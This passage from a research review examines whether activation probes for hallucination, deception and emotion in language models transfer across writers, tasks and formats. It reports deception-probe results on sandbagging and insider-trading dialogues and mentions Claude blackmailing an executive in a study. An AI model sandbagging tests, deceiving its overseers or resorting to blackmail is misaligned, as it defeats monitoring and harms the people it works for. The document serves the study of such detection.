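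For each model, the researchers trained a probe on that model's own answers. The training sets contained about 10,000 answers for Llama-3.1-8B, 9,000 for Llama-3.3-70B, and 2,000 each for Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B. They had every model read the other models' answers to a common set of test questions. A probe's AUC on another model's answers was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUC on its own model's answers.

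Even this small gap may not be due to authorship. Probes on larger models did better on every model's answers, and every probe did better on answers from smaller models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a small model lacks the knowledge to check some of what a larger one writes. A small model's probe would then do worse on a large model's answers even if familiarity had no effect.

They also reversed the test for one model, training a probe on Mistral-Small-24B with Llama-3.1-8B's answers. It performed about as well as a probe trained with Mistral's own answers, with AUCs differing by no more than 0.02.

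These results have three weaknesses as evidence about concept directions:

- The probes in the five-model comparison came with adapters, small trainable additions to the model's earlier layers. An adapter can teach the model to compute something new, so the results don't show that a direction in the unmodified model transfers equally well.
- All five writers are chat models, and their prose may be similarly familiar to each reader. No test used answers by people.
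- Claude labelled both the training and the test answers. A human checker agreed with it on 84 percent of a sample of 50, and any consistent mistakes would make transfer look better than it is.

Obeso and colleagues also trained plain linear probes, which leave the model unchanged, and their results give some evidence about surprise. They trained the probes for the two Llama models on answers from all five models. They then tested these probes on medical questions, which weren't part of the training, and compared them with a detector that used only perplexity.

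| Model and detector | AUC on general questions | AUC on medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Perplexity became less predictive of errors, but the probes didn't get worse. If they mainly measured surprise, they should have declined too.

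In a related comparison, CH-Wang and colleagues fed Llama-2-13B's answers to the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of the model and trained new probes on each. Detection didn't differ significantly between the three models. The comparison between the two smaller models is the most informative, because the 13-billion-parameter model was larger and had written the texts, yet neither difference seems to have given it a measurable advantage. All three models belong to one family, though, so the texts may have been similar to what each would write.

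*HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of false claims in scientific peer reviews, shows how well a detector can transfer without access to the writer's activations. Its detectors are language models fine-tuned to read the text of a review, and they trained only on errors that Qwen3-32B had inserted. When Mistral-Small-3.1 or Llama-3.3-70B inserted the errors instead, following the same procedure, scores changed by 0.01 to 0.02 on one task and generally by no more than 0.05 on the other two.

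The researchers also tried the detectors on 1,161 real reviews in which they had found 20 genuine errors. The best detector they describe found all 20 but had a false alarm rate of 22.1 percent, or roughly 250 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be correct. This shows that training on inserted errors can help to find natural ones, but twenty cases are too few to say how reliably.

### Failure when the writer stays the same

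If probes often fail even when the writer stays the same, a failure after the writer changes is weak evidence of familiarity. CH-Wang and colleagues allow a direct comparison because they also trained probes on Llama's own text from one task and tested them on its text from another. The table shows F1 scores on Llama's own texts.

| Tested on | Trained on human text, same task | Trained on Llama's text, one other task |
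|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.66 | 0.65 and 0.67 |
| Conversations | 0.83 | 0.81 and 0.84 |
| Restaurants | 0.71 | 0.06 and 0.71 |

Changing the task lowered probe scores about as much as changing both the writer and the kind of error, and in one case far more. The cross-task probes had less training data, but that explains little of the drop, since probes trained on the same amount of data from the test task scored 0.70, 0.93 and 0.86. The 0.06 came from the news probe, which had also failed on edited summaries.

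Length has a similar effect. Obeso and colleagues trained linear probes for Llama-3.1-8B on its short answers to trivia questions and tested them on its long answers. Their AUC was about 0.10 lower than that of probes trained on long answers, regardless of the number of training examples. In the other direction, the drop was under 0.05. Llama wrote all of these texts, but moving from short answers to long ones reduced performance more than a typical change of writer did in the five-model comparison.

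The most extreme failures come from probes for deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who trained a probe on identical statements after honest and dishonest instructions, had reported AUCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for Llama-3.3-70B. In 2026, another researcher used three of their test collections to train and test probes on smaller models:

- role-playing, with 84 honest and 203 deceptive dialogues
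- insider trading, with 80 honest and 91 deceptive dialogues
- sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, with 512 honest and 420 deceptive dialogues

Llama-3.3-70B wrote all the responses. Five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters read them, and the researcher trained a separate probe for each model on each collection of dialogues. On unseen dialogues from the same collection, the mean AUC was between 0.88 and 0.91. Over the 30 tests on a different collection, the mean was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing.

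Probes trained on role-playing ranked the sandbagging dialogues in nearly the reverse of the correct order, with five AUCs from 0.157 to 0.273. The other 25 AUCs still average only about 0.52. Reversing the scores would raise those five to between 0.73 and 0.84, but someone monitoring a new collection can't know to reverse them without labelled examples.

The same writer produced all the text, and none of the five readers had written any of it, so a change between self-written and other text can't explain the failures. Format is a likelier cause, because the role-playing dialogues are free conversation and the sandbagging ones have multiple-choice answers. Even in the smallest model, sandbagging probes reached AUCs of 0.99 to 1.00 on the collection they were trained on, which suggests that some superficial feature is enough to identify sandbagging there.

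Narrow training data may be the common cause. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) studied Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and found that probes trained in the standard way were fragile. After training on varied styles, probes on the 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter models reached mean AUCs of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they hadn't seen. The models must therefore have contained a usable signal that the original probes missed. A new style is a smaller change than a new collection of dialogues, so training on varied styles might not fix the failures above. Still, the result suggests that researchers who extract emotion directions could benefit from using text by several writers, even if familiarity has no effect.

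To isolate the effect of changing the writer, a researcher could test a probe on a new topic twice, once with texts by the original writer and once with texts by a new one. The new writer's texts may be harder to classify, so the researcher would also need to test a probe trained on that writer. If this second probe has an AUC of 0.80 on the new writer's texts and the original probe has 0.77, only the difference of 0.03 is due to training on a different writer, even if the original probe scored 0.90 on its own training topics.

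A test of whether a probe for factual errors carries over could use almost identical texts. Researchers who trained GPT-4.1 to admit its mistakes sampled ten of its answers to each exam question. They then showed it either a wrong answer from those samples or one that had not appeared in them, keeping the question, format and phrasing the same. If a probe for falsehood trained on one kind of wrong answer worked equally well on the other, its performance would be hard to explain by the model's familiarity with the answers.

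### When the wording doesn't contain the concept

Transfer tests rely on the concept being present in the text, where any capable reader can find it. Sadness in a story meets this condition, and even word vectors can identify emotions in online comments fairly well without a language model. A made-up date also meets it if the reader knows the correct date. This would explain why hallucination probes transfer well between models when the questions and format stay the same.

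Other concepts depend on why the model wrote something. Suppose two models give the same wrong answer to a chemistry question, word for word. One doesn't know the right answer, and the other does but has learned to hide its knowledge in tests. A third model reading the two transcripts computes the same activations for both because the tokens are identical, so no probe on it can tell the answers apart. Any difference has to be in the activations of the models that wrote them.

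Having a model reread its own answer can recover the activations from when it wrote the answer, but only in the original context. If the model answered wrongly because it was instructed to fail the test, removing that instruction before recording the activations also removes the reason for the wrong answer.

For such concepts, a failed transfer to other writers' text isn't evidence that a probe relies on familiarity, because that text may not produce the relevant state in the reader. A successful transfer can mean that the probe detects clues in the text instead of that state. In the test of deception probes on small models, the small models had no part in Llama-3.3-70B's decisions to deceive, yet the probes averaged about 0.9 on unseen dialogues from the collections used to train them. The probes must have used clues in the dialogues, such as a situation that encourages lying. A probe on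 the 70-billion-parameter model could reach the same score from the same clues without detecting that model's intention to deceive. The researcher who ran the test recommends repeating it with responses that each small model writes itself.

Hallucination depends partly on the writer's internal state, since a model may be unsure of a date as it writes it. But a model reading the text can recognize a wrong date without access to that uncertainty if it knows the right one. Probes succeed on other models' answers, so much hallucination can be detected without the writer's uncertainty. That uncertainty may still help, because a probe on the writer can use both it and the writer's knowledge of the facts.

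Emotion vectors are also used both to detect emotion in a text and to explain the model's own behavior. When Sofroniew and colleagues use them to find sad passages in documents, the sadness is in the text, so human-written documents are a fair test. When they use the "desperate" vector to explain why Claude blackmails an executive, the claim is about Claude's state as it writes. Testing that claim requires Claude's own output in its original context. Using another writer's text would remove the state in question, so the test has to control for familiarity by comparing outputs that are equally predictable to Claude.
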